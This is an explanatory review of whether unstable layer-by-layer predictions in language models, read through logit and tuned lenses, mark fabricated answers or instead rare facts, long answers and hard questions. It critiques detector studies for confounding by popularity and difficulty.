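# Unstable layer-by-layer predictions in language models: fabrication, rare facts or hard questions?

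## Layer-by-layer predictions and the claim that instability signals fabrication

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often thirty or more, and convert the last layer's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same conversion after any earlier layer to get a provisional prediction of the next token. The *prediction trajectory* is the sequence of these predictions at one position in the text, from the first layer to the last.

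For some questions, the model's eventual answer becomes the top-ranked token midway through the layers and stays there, while for others the top-ranked token keeps changing and the answer appears only in the last layer or two. Several methods for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) treat this instability as a warning sign. They are based on the idea that a model retrieves a stored fact at a fairly predictable depth, but has nothing to retrieve when it is making something up.

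Unstable predictions may instead accompany rare facts and hard questions, whether the answer is right or wrong. Choosing between the two explanations requires a narrow definition of *fabrication* as a wrong answer that the model produces without stored knowledge linking that answer to the subject of the question. Many wrong answers don't fit this definition, such as a popular misconception that the model recalls because it appeared thousands of times in the training text.

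### The residual stream and two ways to read it

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama2-7B, a model from Meta that recurs in this research). Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The term $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and $m_\ell$ comes from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector is a running total of everything computed so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of this running total as the *residual stream*.

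After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The *logit lens*, a technique from 2020, applies these same two operations to an intermediate vector:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

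It needs no training, which explains much of its popularity. To see what it leaves out, write the model's true output in terms of the vector at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{Output} = \text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L}(a_j + m_j)\Big)W_U$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the remaining layers' updates to zero. This is a slight approximation two layers from the end but a large one near the start, where most of the updates are still to come.

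Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, proposed a correction. Their *tuned lens* first multiplies the intermediate vector by a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a learned constant $b_\ell$, with a separate pair for every layer, and only then applies the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

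Training adjusts each pair to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's own final prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Training does not use the correct answers, which matters because a probe trained on them could learn facts that the model lacks.

The two lenses mostly agree in late layers but can differ considerably in early ones. One reason is that the updates still to come may have an average far from zero. The logit lens omits this constant, which the model relies on, and $b_\ell$ restores it. *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of the method's software, also explains that representations can be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers, so a direction that stands for "France" at layer 6 may differ from the one that the output matrix associates with "France". The matrix $A_\ell$ compensates for this.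 A few outlier dimensions with very high variance, spread unevenly over the layers, further distort the logit lens's readout.

The distortion can be large. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues compared the average prediction under the logit lens with the model's average final prediction and found a gap of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top-ranked token is often the input token in more than half the layers. The logit lens and the tuned lens also err in opposite directions on word frequency. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that the top-ranked tokens in early layers were mostly common under the tuned lens and mostly rare under the logit lens. The number of times the top-ranked token changes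 from layer 1 upward therefore depends partly on the properties of the lens.

Causal evidence supports the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues erased directions in the residual stream and found that those with the most influence on the lens's output also tended to have the most influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at one layer of Pythia 410M. Still, both lenses show only what an intermediate vector implies about the next token. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers store features in small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there. A fact could be stored this way for many layers before it affects the predicted token, so its late appearance in a lens's predictions is weak evidence that the model retrieved it late.

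### Measures of instability

"Unstable" covers several measurements. The *first-appearance layer* of a token is the first layer at which it enters the top *k* predictions, whether or not it stays there. The value of *k* has to be reported with it, because a token usually enters the top ten well before it ranks first. The *settling layer*, which Belrose and colleagues call "prediction depth", is the first layer from which the final answer token stays top-ranked through to the output. The *number of top-token changes* is the number of pairs of neighbouring layers whose top-ranked tokens differ.

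To see how far these can diverge, suppose an eight-layer model completes "The capital of Australia is", and "Canberra" is a single token in its vocabulary.

| Layer (invented example) | Top-ranked token | Rank of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 4,000 |
| 2 | the | 900 |
| 3 | a | 210 |
| 4 | Sydney | 8 |
| 5 | Canberra | 1 |
| 6 | Sydney | 2 |
| 7 | Canberra | 1 |
| 8 | Canberra | 1 |

The first-appearance layer is 5 with *k* = 1 and 4 with *k* = 10. "Canberra" loses first place at layer 6 and regains it at layer 7, so the settling layer is 7. The correct answer therefore first appears about halfway through the network but settles just before the end. The top-ranked token changes five times, once at every step from layer 2 to layer 7.

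All three measures ignore how close the contest was. Two further ones use the full probability distribution $p_\ell$ at each layer. *Layer-wise entropy* measures how widely a layer's prediction spreads over the vocabulary:

$$H(p_\ell) = -\sum_v p_\ell(v)\log_2 p_\ell(v)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 15 bits when the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2's vocabulary share it equally. Entropy describes each layer separately, so a trajectory that jumps from near-certainty about one city to near-certainty about another has low entropy at both layers. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* captures the jump. For neighbouring layers with distributions $p$ and $q$ and their average $r = (p+q)/2$, it is

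$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,r) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\,\|\,r)$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no token in common. If "Canberra" led "Sydney" by 51% to 49% at layer 5 and trailed by the same margin at layer 6, the divergence would be about 0.0003 bits, a negligible movement that the count of top-token changes registers as a full reversal.

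Published measures often have similar names but measure different things. Gupta and colleagues' "decision flip rate" is the share of positions whose top-ranked token at a given layer differs from the final one. It does not count how many times the top-ranked token changes from layer to layer. Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, defines a "saturation layer" as the first layer at which a token's rank stays the same for five consecutive layers. A token can therefore saturate at rank 40 and never come near the top. Depths from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same measure and the same lens.

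### How a model recalls a fact

The expectation that recalled facts have a characteristic trajectory rests on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which give a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership) and leave the model to supply the answer (Apple). In their account, early layers, mainly through their MLPs, add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Middle layers then carry the relation to the last token of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention heads use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's position and bring it to the last token, where the prediction forms. To locate these steps, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to chosen words over a window of layers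 and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Blocking the relation words lowered it by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect occurred at higher layers.

A reader watching the last position would therefore expect little sign of the answer for half the network and then a rise. But the evidence for this account is narrower than its frequent use suggests. Geva and colleagues analysed only prompts that the models answered correctly, about 1,200 each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, so their results do not cover errors. They saw the extraction step in about 70% of the predictions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some attention heads attend to the relation and hardly to the subject, and promote answers of the right type whatever the subject is. For a question about a capital city, such heads would promote capitals in general. Preliminary results in the same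 study suggest that this independence from the subject weakens in larger models. Where it holds, these heads can promote a fabricated answer of the right type as they would a correct one, so its rise need not look erratic.

### The inference, premise by premise

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, carried the comparison over to wrong answers. They reported that the probability of a correctly recalled answer climbs steeply in the middle to later layers, while wrong outputs rarely show such a climb. Spelled out, the step from there to a fabrication detector needs three premises:

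1. When a model recalls a stored answer, the answer settles in a characteristic way.
2. When a model fabricates an answer, the answer does not settle in that way.
3. Nothing else produces the same difference between trajectories.

If all three premises hold, an abnormal trajectory is a sign of fabrication. A detector can still work despite some exceptions, since it only has to be right more often than not. But if any one premise fails systematically, the detector is not detecting fabrication in particular.

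The evidence for premise 1 is that correct answers in Llama2-7B-chat mostly surfaced around layer 20 of 32 when Jiang and colleagues averaged over each type of question. These averages reveal little about how widely individual answers vary. The layer where correct answers about obscure subjects settle matters most, because if it is much later than for famous subjects, the "characteristic" trajectory belongs to well-known facts rather than to recall in general.

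Jiang and colleagues' own results cast doubt on premise 2. Under the logit lens, the wrong outputs became visible only in the last two layers. Under the tuned lens, the same kind of output was evident before layer 20, and in one worked example from the first layer. A rule that treats late emergence as a sign of fabrication would therefore flag these errors with the logit lens but miss them with the tuned lens. With both lenses, the curve lacks a steep climb in the middle, so its shape is a better candidate for the signal than lateness. Comparisons of right and wrong answers about the same fact test this premise directly, as do cases in which a wrong answer comes from the same process as correct recall.

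Premise 3 is the most open to objection because many things affect a trajectory, including word class and answer length, which have nothing to do with truth. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. In Pythia-6.9B, a correct one-token answer first appeared around layer 15, and the first token of a longer correct answer around layer 25. Both factors can affect a comparison of right and wrong answers. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the right answer for Isaac Barrow's field is "mathematics", and the wrong output begins "not clear from the provided biographical information". The two curves then track a noun and the word "not", and some of the gap between them may come from the difference between content words and function words.

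The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks preceded by examples with systematically wrong labels. GPT-J's accuracy, averaged over fourteen tasks, was about 37% at full depth and about 48% with every layer after the sixteenth zeroed out. The late layers made its answers worse because attention heads there copied the false labels. These were tasks such as judging sentiment, not questions of fact, so the result establishes only that a misleading context can make a model's late predictions worse than those a few layers earlier. Difficulty in general may also affect late predictions. Belrose and colleagues found that, on every multiple-choice task they report, predictions settled in later layers for items that the model had taken longer to learn in training.

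Rathi's project shows how easy it is to overlook premise 3. It reports that tokens whose rank improves sharply only in the last quarter of the network are wrong 86.1% of the time, under a scoring rule that also accepts synonyms. The test material was running text from news, scientific abstracts, children's stories and social media, and "wrong" meant that the model's top prediction differed from the next word. By that standard the models missed 81.4% of verbs at every layer, probably mostly because many different verbs can continue a sentence. A late rise in such data may therefore mean only that several words would fit, with no fact involved. The project also tracks the rank of the *correct* next token, which is unknown when a model is answering a real question.

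### Confounding, AUROC and the four cases

Premise 3 is threatened by confounding. A *confounder* is a variable that affects two things and so makes them correlate without a direct link. Among schoolchildren, for example, larger shoes go with better reading because age affects both, and the correlation largely disappears among children of the same age. Here the possible confounders are rarity and difficulty, either of which could delay settling and also make an error more likely.

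Detector studies usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Suppose the score is the settling layer, two wrong answers settle at layers 5 and 7, and two correct ones settle at layers 4 and 6. The wrong answer settles later in three of the four wrong-correct pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

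Confounding alone can produce an AUROC well above chance. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous subjects, gets 90 right, and always settles on its answer at layer 20. It also answers 100 questions about obscure subjects, gets 40 right, and always settles at layer 28. Within either group, the settling layer does not distinguish wrong answers from right ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the groups gives 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones, or 9,100 pairs. The wrong answer settles later in 5,400 pairs and ties in 3,300, which gives an AUROC of 0.77. This is not far below the 0.815 that Rathi reports for a trajectory score, though in this example it results entirely from the difference between famous and obscure subjects.

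Sorting answers by both rarity and correctness solves this problem. The two explanations make different predictions in only two of the four resulting cases, when the model gets a rare fact right or a common fact wrong.

| Case | If instability marks fabrication | If instability marks rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Popular subject, right answer | Settles normally | Settles normally |
| Rare subject, right answer | Settles normally | Late or unstable |
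| Rare subject, wrong answer | Late or unstable | Late or unstable |
| Popular subject, wrong answer | Late or unstable | Settles normally |

If a test set consists mainly of easy questions answered correctly and obscure ones answered wrongly, its results will fit both the claim that instability signals fabrication and the claim that it signals an obscure subject. Distinguishing between these claims requires correct answers about obscure subjects and wrong answers about famous ones.

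"Popular" generally refers to the entity in the question, and researchers estimate its popularity with a proxy such as views of its Wikipedia page; Jiang and colleagues used a year of page views. A question about a popular entity can still ask for a rare fact, such as where a famous quarterback went to primary school. Some wrong answers about popular subjects are also stored falsehoods. If a model calls Sydney the capital of Australia because its training text often said so, both explanations would predict an early, steady trajectory. Testing the claim about fabrication therefore requires a wrong answer without such a stored link.

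Questions in any of the four cases can vary in difficulty. "Who is the mother of this singer?" and "In which year was this singer's mother born?" can be about the same celebrity, but the second question takes an extra step. Unless the questions in different cases match in form, a difference in settling could come from that extra step rather than from rarity or fabrication.

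## Fact rarity and the depth at which correct answers settle

Correct answers about obscure subjects should settle at the usual depth if unstable predictions indicate fabrication, and later if they indicate rare facts. Testing this requires a definition of "rare", because researchers use the word for four different quantities, and each could delay an answer for a different reason.

### Four kinds of rarity

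*Token frequency* is how often the answer's token occurs in text of any kind. *Answer length* is the number of tokens in the answer. An obscure name usually takes several, because a model's vocabulary has whole tokens for frequent strings and splits the rest into fragments. *Entity popularity* is how popular the subject of the question is. *Fact rarity* is how seldom the training text connects that subject with the answer.

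*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025), a set of small language models released with their annotated training text, uses the Wikipedia article on the American footballer Josh Allen as an illustration, and he can serve as an example here too. The article mentions his team, his birthday and his work for a children's hospital. The entries below are rough judgements, not counts.

| Question | Answer | First token | Answer length | Subject | Link |
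|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which team does Josh Allen play for? | Buffalo Bills | Fairly common | Two or more tokens | Popular | Frequent |
| In which month was Josh Allen born? | May | Very common | One token | Popular | Rare |
| Which hospital is Josh Allen a spokesperson for? | John R. Oishei Children's Hospital | Common | Many tokens | Popular | Rare |
| In which month was a certain reserve player of the 1950s born? | May | Very common | One token | Obscure | Very rare |

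Sorting these questions by entity popularity would put the first three in one group, though they have little else in common. The second and fourth have the same one-token answer, but their subjects are at opposite ends of the popularity scale.

The same divergence appears in real test sets. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, used about 26,000 questions from existing datasets on the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They estimated an entity's popularity from the number of language versions of Wikipedia that cover it, and the frequency of a link from the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both entities. Among the questions that ChatGPT answered correctly, the typical song was less popular than the typical film (a median of 10 language versions against 22), but its link to the answer was nearly twice as frequent (17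 articles against 9). The players' birthplaces were the most popular answers, with a median of 132 language versions, but had the rarest links, with a median of 3 articles. Ni and colleagues compared the popularity of the entity in the question, the popularity of the answer and the frequency of the link. Link frequency had the strongest correlation with accuracy when they held the other two constant, which suggests that entity popularity is a proxy for it.

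### PopQA and the limits of page views

Counting links is laborious, so most researchers use entity popularity anyway, usually from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced PopQA in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They sampled facts of 16 types, such as occupations and film directors, from the Wikidata knowledge base, turned each into a question with a fixed template, and recorded the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They preferred page views to counts in training text because linking entities across billions of tokens takes a lot of computation, simpler counts are noisy, and the training text of models such as GPT-3 was not public.

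Page views predict accuracy, but only loosely. Across ten models, the correlation between answering correctly and the logarithm of the subject's page views ranged from roughly 0.1 for GPT-Neo-1.3B to roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 davinci-003. On the 4,000 least popular questions, davinci-003 still got 19% right. Those roughly 760 correct answers on obscure subjects provide plenty of cases for testing the fabrication claim.

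Some of those answers will be good guesses, however. On questions about a subject's country, accuracy was high and did not rise with popularity, which Mallen and colleagues attributed to clues in the names. In *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026), a study of how four models converge on answers to factual questions, a vector built only from the spelling of the question identified the model's answer in 11% to 18% of cases, compared with 6% to 8% by chance. A correct answer about an obscure subject can therefore come from a surname rather than a stored fact, in which case its trajectory would not show how the model recalls rare facts.

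Page views also record what people look up, while a model learns from what people have written, perhaps years earlier. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the average log-probability that 22 models assigned to the tokens of each entity's name. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. A correlation of 0.70 leaves about half the variation in rank unexplained. Log-probability is also an imperfect measure of how often a name occurs, since a rare name made of predictable tokens can still have a high one.

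The link between low popularity and error also varies from model to model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) split 600 entities into three popularity tiers by their number of Wikidata statements. DeepSeek V3.2's precision (the share of its claims that were correct) rose from 0.374 in the least popular tier to 0.480 in the most popular. GPT-5.4's fell from 0.69 to 0.622, although it recalled more about popular entities, and Llama 4 Scout's changed little. Popularity can confound a detector's results only if it is related to error in the model being tested, so a correction developed on one model may not work for another.

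Direct counts of links avoid some of these problems but are easy to get wrong. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the team "the Bills", "Buffalo" or just "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds passages about the city. Gottesman and colleagues labelled the entities that such expressions refer to throughout English Wikipedia and trained their models on that text. Precision stayed above 97% when they searched by entity, however many passages they retrieved, but fell as low as 27% when they searched by string. Their models answered only 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly overall but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occurred together. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) likewise found that the estimated frequency of a fact in the training text of OLMo, an open model, strongly predicted correct recall. Researchers can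 therefore measure fact rarity for open models, but those who measured trajectories in the studies below did not.

### Common tokens lead in the early layers

Token frequency has the best-documented effect on the depth at which predictions settle. Gupta and colleagues cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens to follow next-token predictions across the layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They also ranked each model's vocabulary by frequency, and the ten most frequent tokens account for about a quarter of Wikipedia's text. In Pythia-6.9B, one of these ten was the top prediction for more than 75% of passages at the first layer, but for only 33% at the last. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent were the top prediction in only about 10% of cases in the early layers, but several times as often at the end.

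By the final layer, about 80% of the first-layer predictions that were among the ten most frequent tokens had been replaced. This affects any count of top-token changes, because a model that ends on a rare surname will usually have ranked a common word first at an earlier layer, while a model that ends on "the" may have ranked it first from the start.

The tuned lens could have created this pattern by itself, because its training loss gives the most weight to frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the loss reduced a thousandfold. "The" was still the second most frequent top-ranked token in the early layers, which rules out the loss weighting as the sole cause, at least for this token.

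It is less clear that these early predictions are guesses by the model, as Gupta and colleagues call them. If an early vector contained no information about the next token, a lens trained to match the model's final predictions would do best by returning their average, which ranks common tokens highest. "The" may therefore lead early only because the early vectors contain little information about the next token.

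The delay for rare tokens extends well beyond the first layers. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), predictions converged between 61% and 90% of the way through the network, and those for rare tokens converged later in every model. To check whether the logit lens had caused this, the researchers trained tuned lenses for five Pythia models. The delay appeared in all five, at 0.73 to 1.25 times its size under the logit lens. A detector that flags late settling will therefore tend to flag rare words in true and false statements alike.

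### How spelling can delay an answer

Answer length also affects the depth at which correct answers settle. Gupta and colleagues tested models on MQuAKE, a set of about 9,200 facts, and kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers appeared around layer 15, and the first token of longer answers appeared about ten layers later. In Llama3-8B, the two appeared around layers 20 and 25. The later tokens of a longer answer appeared at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token is hard because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer.

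They also recorded the *last* time a token crossed each rank threshold, which is close to the settling layer, and found a similar pattern, so the delay is not limited to first appearances. The gap between short and long answers disappeared when the models recalled something false, so the delay is specific to correct answers. The comparison between token positions is rough, though. For two-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token's average covers 353 prompts and the second's covers 2,085, so the two averages describe largely different questions.

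Splitting an obscure name into several tokens could make its trajectory look late and unstable even when the model has learned the fact. Suppose a model has learned two capitals equally well, Paris and Ouagadougou, and its vocabulary has a token for "Paris" but splits "Ouagadougou" into pieces beginning with "Ou". A lens can show "Paris" in first place as soon as the vector at the last position favours Paris. For Ouagadougou, the model must also get from the city to the first fragment of its spelling, which many unrelated words share. Until then, the top-ranked tokens may be whole words that suit the question, such as the names of other capitals, and each swap between them adds to the count of changes.

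This account is a conjecture, but Rana's results make it plausible. Rana asked four models 2,256 questions with 62 recurring answers (countries, cities, languages and sports) and recorded the vector at the last position of the prompt after every layer. Questions that received the same answer had similar vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of questions whose vector lay closest to the average for their own answer rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, less than halfway through the network. Rana then removed from the vectors every direction that the output matrix uses for the tokens of the 62 answers. Near the end of the network, the vectors still identified the answer for 94% of questions, the same share as before the removal. A logit lens depends on those directions, so it can miss an answer that is already present in another form.

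Answer length and obscurity are also confounded in Gupta and colleagues' data. One-token answers are likely to be well-known names, because frequent strings get their own tokens. The ten-layer gap in Pythia-6.9B could therefore come from the number of tokens in the answer, the rarity of the fact, or differences in the kind of fact, since countries are often one token and people seldom are. A fair comparison of famous and obscure subjects would need answers of equal length, and ideally the same answers.

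### Late, or never?

Gao (2026) reports the highest figures for late answers in *MechLens*, a set of tools for studying and altering a model's internal computations. Gao used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions. For each question, Gao used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the first token of the reference answer entered the top ten predictions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9% of these tokens did not enter the top ten at any layer before the last. Gao calls this "late crystallization" and concludes that factual knowledge becomes explicit abruptly at the end of the network.

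| Model | Factual questions scored as late | Sentiment task scored as late | Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4% | 100% | Not reported |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8% | 100% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 0.5% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 49.5% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.1% | 2.0% | 20.4% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the factual figures for Llama and Mistral are 70.4% and 26.8%.)

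The conclusion depends on how Gao scored answers that never appeared. If a token did not enter the top ten at any intermediate layer, Gao assigned it to the final layer, whether or not it was in the top ten there. The results table labels this row "final / never". The tracked token also belongs to the right answer, which is often not the one the model would give. Gao kept all 817 questions and reports no filter for correctness, and the three models with published scores picked the right option only about a fifth of the time. When a model does not have the right answer, there is no reason to expect that answer's token to appear at any layer.

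The published numbers for Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with anywhere from about 36% to 100% of its correct answers being late. The model chose correctly on about 181 questions, and 702 of its answers count as late while 115 do not. If all 115 were correct, about 66 of the correct answers were late. If none were, all the correct answers were late. This range also assumes that the model would be right about as often without being shown options, which may not be true.

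Another of Gao's results suggests that "never" is common. When the threshold is tightened from the top ten to the top rank, the share of late answers in Qwen2.5-7B reaches 100%, which means that none of the 817 reference answers had its first token in first place at any layer before the last. That would be unsurprising if the model were mostly going to output a different word, but strange if it were recalling many of these answers, since correct one-token answers in Gupta and colleagues' models ranked first by layer 15 or 20 on average.

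The sentiment task, which Gao included as a control, supports the same conclusion. Models had to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B had almost no late answers, while Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B had 100%. Gao explains that these last two models cannot do the task without examples and leaves them out of the comparison. But this means that inability to answer produces 100% late answers, and the same two models also have the highest percentages of late answers on the factual questions.

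Gao cites agreement between lenses as evidence that the effect is real, since a tuned lens gave 85.7%, almost the same as the logit lens. But the lenses would also agree on answers that never appear, because neither lens can detect them. They differ widely on the answers that did appear. Across all answers, the average first-appearance layer, out of 28, was 27.3 with the logit lens and 25.1 with the tuned lens. Since both lenses place about 86% of answers at layer 28, the rest must average about layer 23 with the logit lens and about layer 8 with the tuned lens. One likely reason is that TruthfulQA's reference answers are mostly whole sentences, many of which open with a word such as "The" or "No", and the tuned lens ranks such words high in early layers regardless of the question.

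Training the model to follow instructions also lowered the share of late answers in Qwen2.5-7B, from 85.9% to 37.3%. Gao takes this as a sign that instruction tuning changes how the model recalls facts. It could equally be that the base model often continues a question with something other than an answer, in which case there is no reason to expect the reference token.

Separating "late" from "never" is not difficult. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports them separately for a twelve-layer model reading ordinary text with a tuned lens. The correct next token first reached the top rank at the last layer in 3.0% of cases and never reached it in 53.0%. Gao's scoring rule would count all 56% as late, though only about one in nineteen of those cases was. Gao's replications, with 77.7% late in the larger Qwen2.5-14B and 98.2% on the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, use the same measure, as does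 Gao's contrast between computable and memorised answers, so these results don't separate late from never either. The percentages in *MechLens* describe how seldom the first token of a reference answer surfaces before the end, not when a model settles on an answer that it gets right.

### Popularity and depth

The closest test of whether entity popularity affects depth comes from Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*. For each type of fact in PopQA, they compared batches of 50 questions of high, medium and low popularity, and worded every question in ten ways. They gave the questions to five Llama-2 models, each time after 16 worked examples of the same type, and converted the vector after every layer into a prediction. Their measure of distance from the right answer is the KL divergence from a distribution that puts all its probability on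 the answer's first token $a$, which simplifies to

$$D_\ell = -\log p_\ell(a)$$

The distance therefore falls as the right answer becomes more probable. It fell in earlier layers for the batches of popular questions than for the other batches.

Rare facts settling late could produce this pattern, but so can a difference in accuracy alone, because the batches mix right and wrong answers and models answer more of the popular questions correctly. Suppose that for every correct answer, popular or not, the distance falls by one bit per layer, from 16 bits at layer 15 to 1 bit at layer 30, and that for every wrong answer it stays at 16. If the model gets 80% of the popular questions right, their average distance falls to 12 bits by layer 20. If it gets 20% of the unpopular ones right, their average never falls below 13 bits. The popular batch seems to converge much earlier, even though correct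 answers follow the same course in both.

The definition of popularity is another problem. Bajpai and colleagues average the page views of the subject and the answer, so a question about an unknown person born in London can rank as popular because of London. Popular answers also tend to be short and consist of common tokens, both of which make an answer settle at an earlier layer. Comparing questions of the same type only reduces this problem. The readout is also questionable. The paper describes using the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, whereas the logit lens uses the output matrix, and the two are separate in Llama-2 models.

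Not all of their findings suggest that popular facts are more stable. In most models and popularity groups, the distance from the right answer increased again in the last layers before the output. For the type of fact they illustrate, the screenwriters of films, answer quality varied more between wordings when the question was popular. A model may converge early on an answer about a popular subject but give a different answer when the question is reworded.

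No published study appears to plot the settling layer against entity popularity for correct answers alone. Rana's questions would suit such a test. About a third of the subjects have articles in 1 to 4 language editions of Wikipedia, a third in 5 to 19, and a third in 20 or more. The same answers recur across subjects, so one could compare a famous and an obscure citizen of Argentina while holding the answer's length and token frequency constant. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% of questions had a vector closest to the average for their own answer at layer 15. That share peaked at 94% in a later layer, so a sizeable minority of questions reached this point only after layer 15. Rana reports that the model answered 63% of the plainly worded test questions correctly, but not how many of the late answers were correct or whether they concerned the obscure subjects. The data and code are public, so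 others could check.

The evidence that correct answers about obscure subjects settle late is so far indirect, and the best of it concerns how the answer is written. On that evidence, a rare, many-token name should settle late as an answer even when the subject is famous, and an obscure player's birthplace should settle without delay if it is Chicago. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examines popularity itself by comparing the least and most popular fifths of a set of facts. The two groups differed by only about 5 percentage points in how often models had the fact stored, but by far more in how often a model could produce a stored fact without reasoning first. Rare facts thus seem harder to retrieve even when the model has them. It is not known whether they also take more layers to retrieve, because the reasoning that helped consisted of additional text, and a model has the same number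 of layers for every token.

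## Question difficulty and the depth at which answers settle

A question's difficulty depends on more than how well known its subject is. Most people have heard of Albert Einstein, but few could say which day of the week he was born on (a Friday). Few people outside Japan know the city of Higashikurume, but many could guess its country from the name. If answers to hard questions settle late and are also wrong more often, difficulty can confound a detector's results, even when the subjects compared are equally popular.

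### What "hard" can mean

Researchers measure a question's difficulty in at least four ways: the share of people or other models that answer it wrongly, the tested model's own error rate over repeated attempts or similar questions, the number of steps between question and answer, and ambiguity, or how far the question supports more than one answer.

The Einstein question takes two steps, recalling the date and working out the weekday, unless the model has memorised the weekday. The number of steps therefore depends on the model as well as the question. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" takes one step but is ambiguous, because Spain won in women's football, Australia in men's cricket and South Africa in men's rugby. The prediction could be unstable without any fabrication or rare fact, because the top-ranked token could move between these three correct answers from layer to layer.

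### Prediction depth in image classifiers

The claim that hard inputs settle late owes much to research on image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, proposed to measure the difficulty of a picture by the number of layers the network needs to classify it. Intermediate layers of a classifier do not output labels, so they obtained labels from similar training images:

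1. Pass every training image through the trained network and store its vector at selected layers, including the raw input and the final output.
2. Do the same with the picture of interest, and at each of those layers find the 30 training images with the closest vectors.
3. Take the most common label among the 30 as that layer's classification.
4. Find the earliest layer from which all these classifications match the network's final output. That layer is the *prediction depth*. It is 0 if they match from the raw input onwards.

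If the network finally labels a photograph "bird", and the 30 neighbours are mostly aeroplanes at first but mostly birds from layer 3 to the end, the photograph's prediction depth is 3. Misclassified photographs also have a prediction depth, because the definition does not use the true label.

Across three network designs and four image datasets, networks were more likely to label an image correctly when its prediction depth was low, and they settled on its label earlier in training. The gap between the scores of the top two labels was also larger for these images. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between prediction depth and this gap was −0.70.

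Prediction depth is also related to how much networks agree with each other. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different random selections of the images and noted the most common label for each image among the networks that had not trained on it. Nearly all of these networks chose the same label for an image when its prediction settled early, whether or not that label was right. When the prediction settled late, the label often depended on which images a network had trained on and on its random starting point. A low prediction depth is therefore evidence that other networks would classify the image the same way, and that classification is usually but not always correct.

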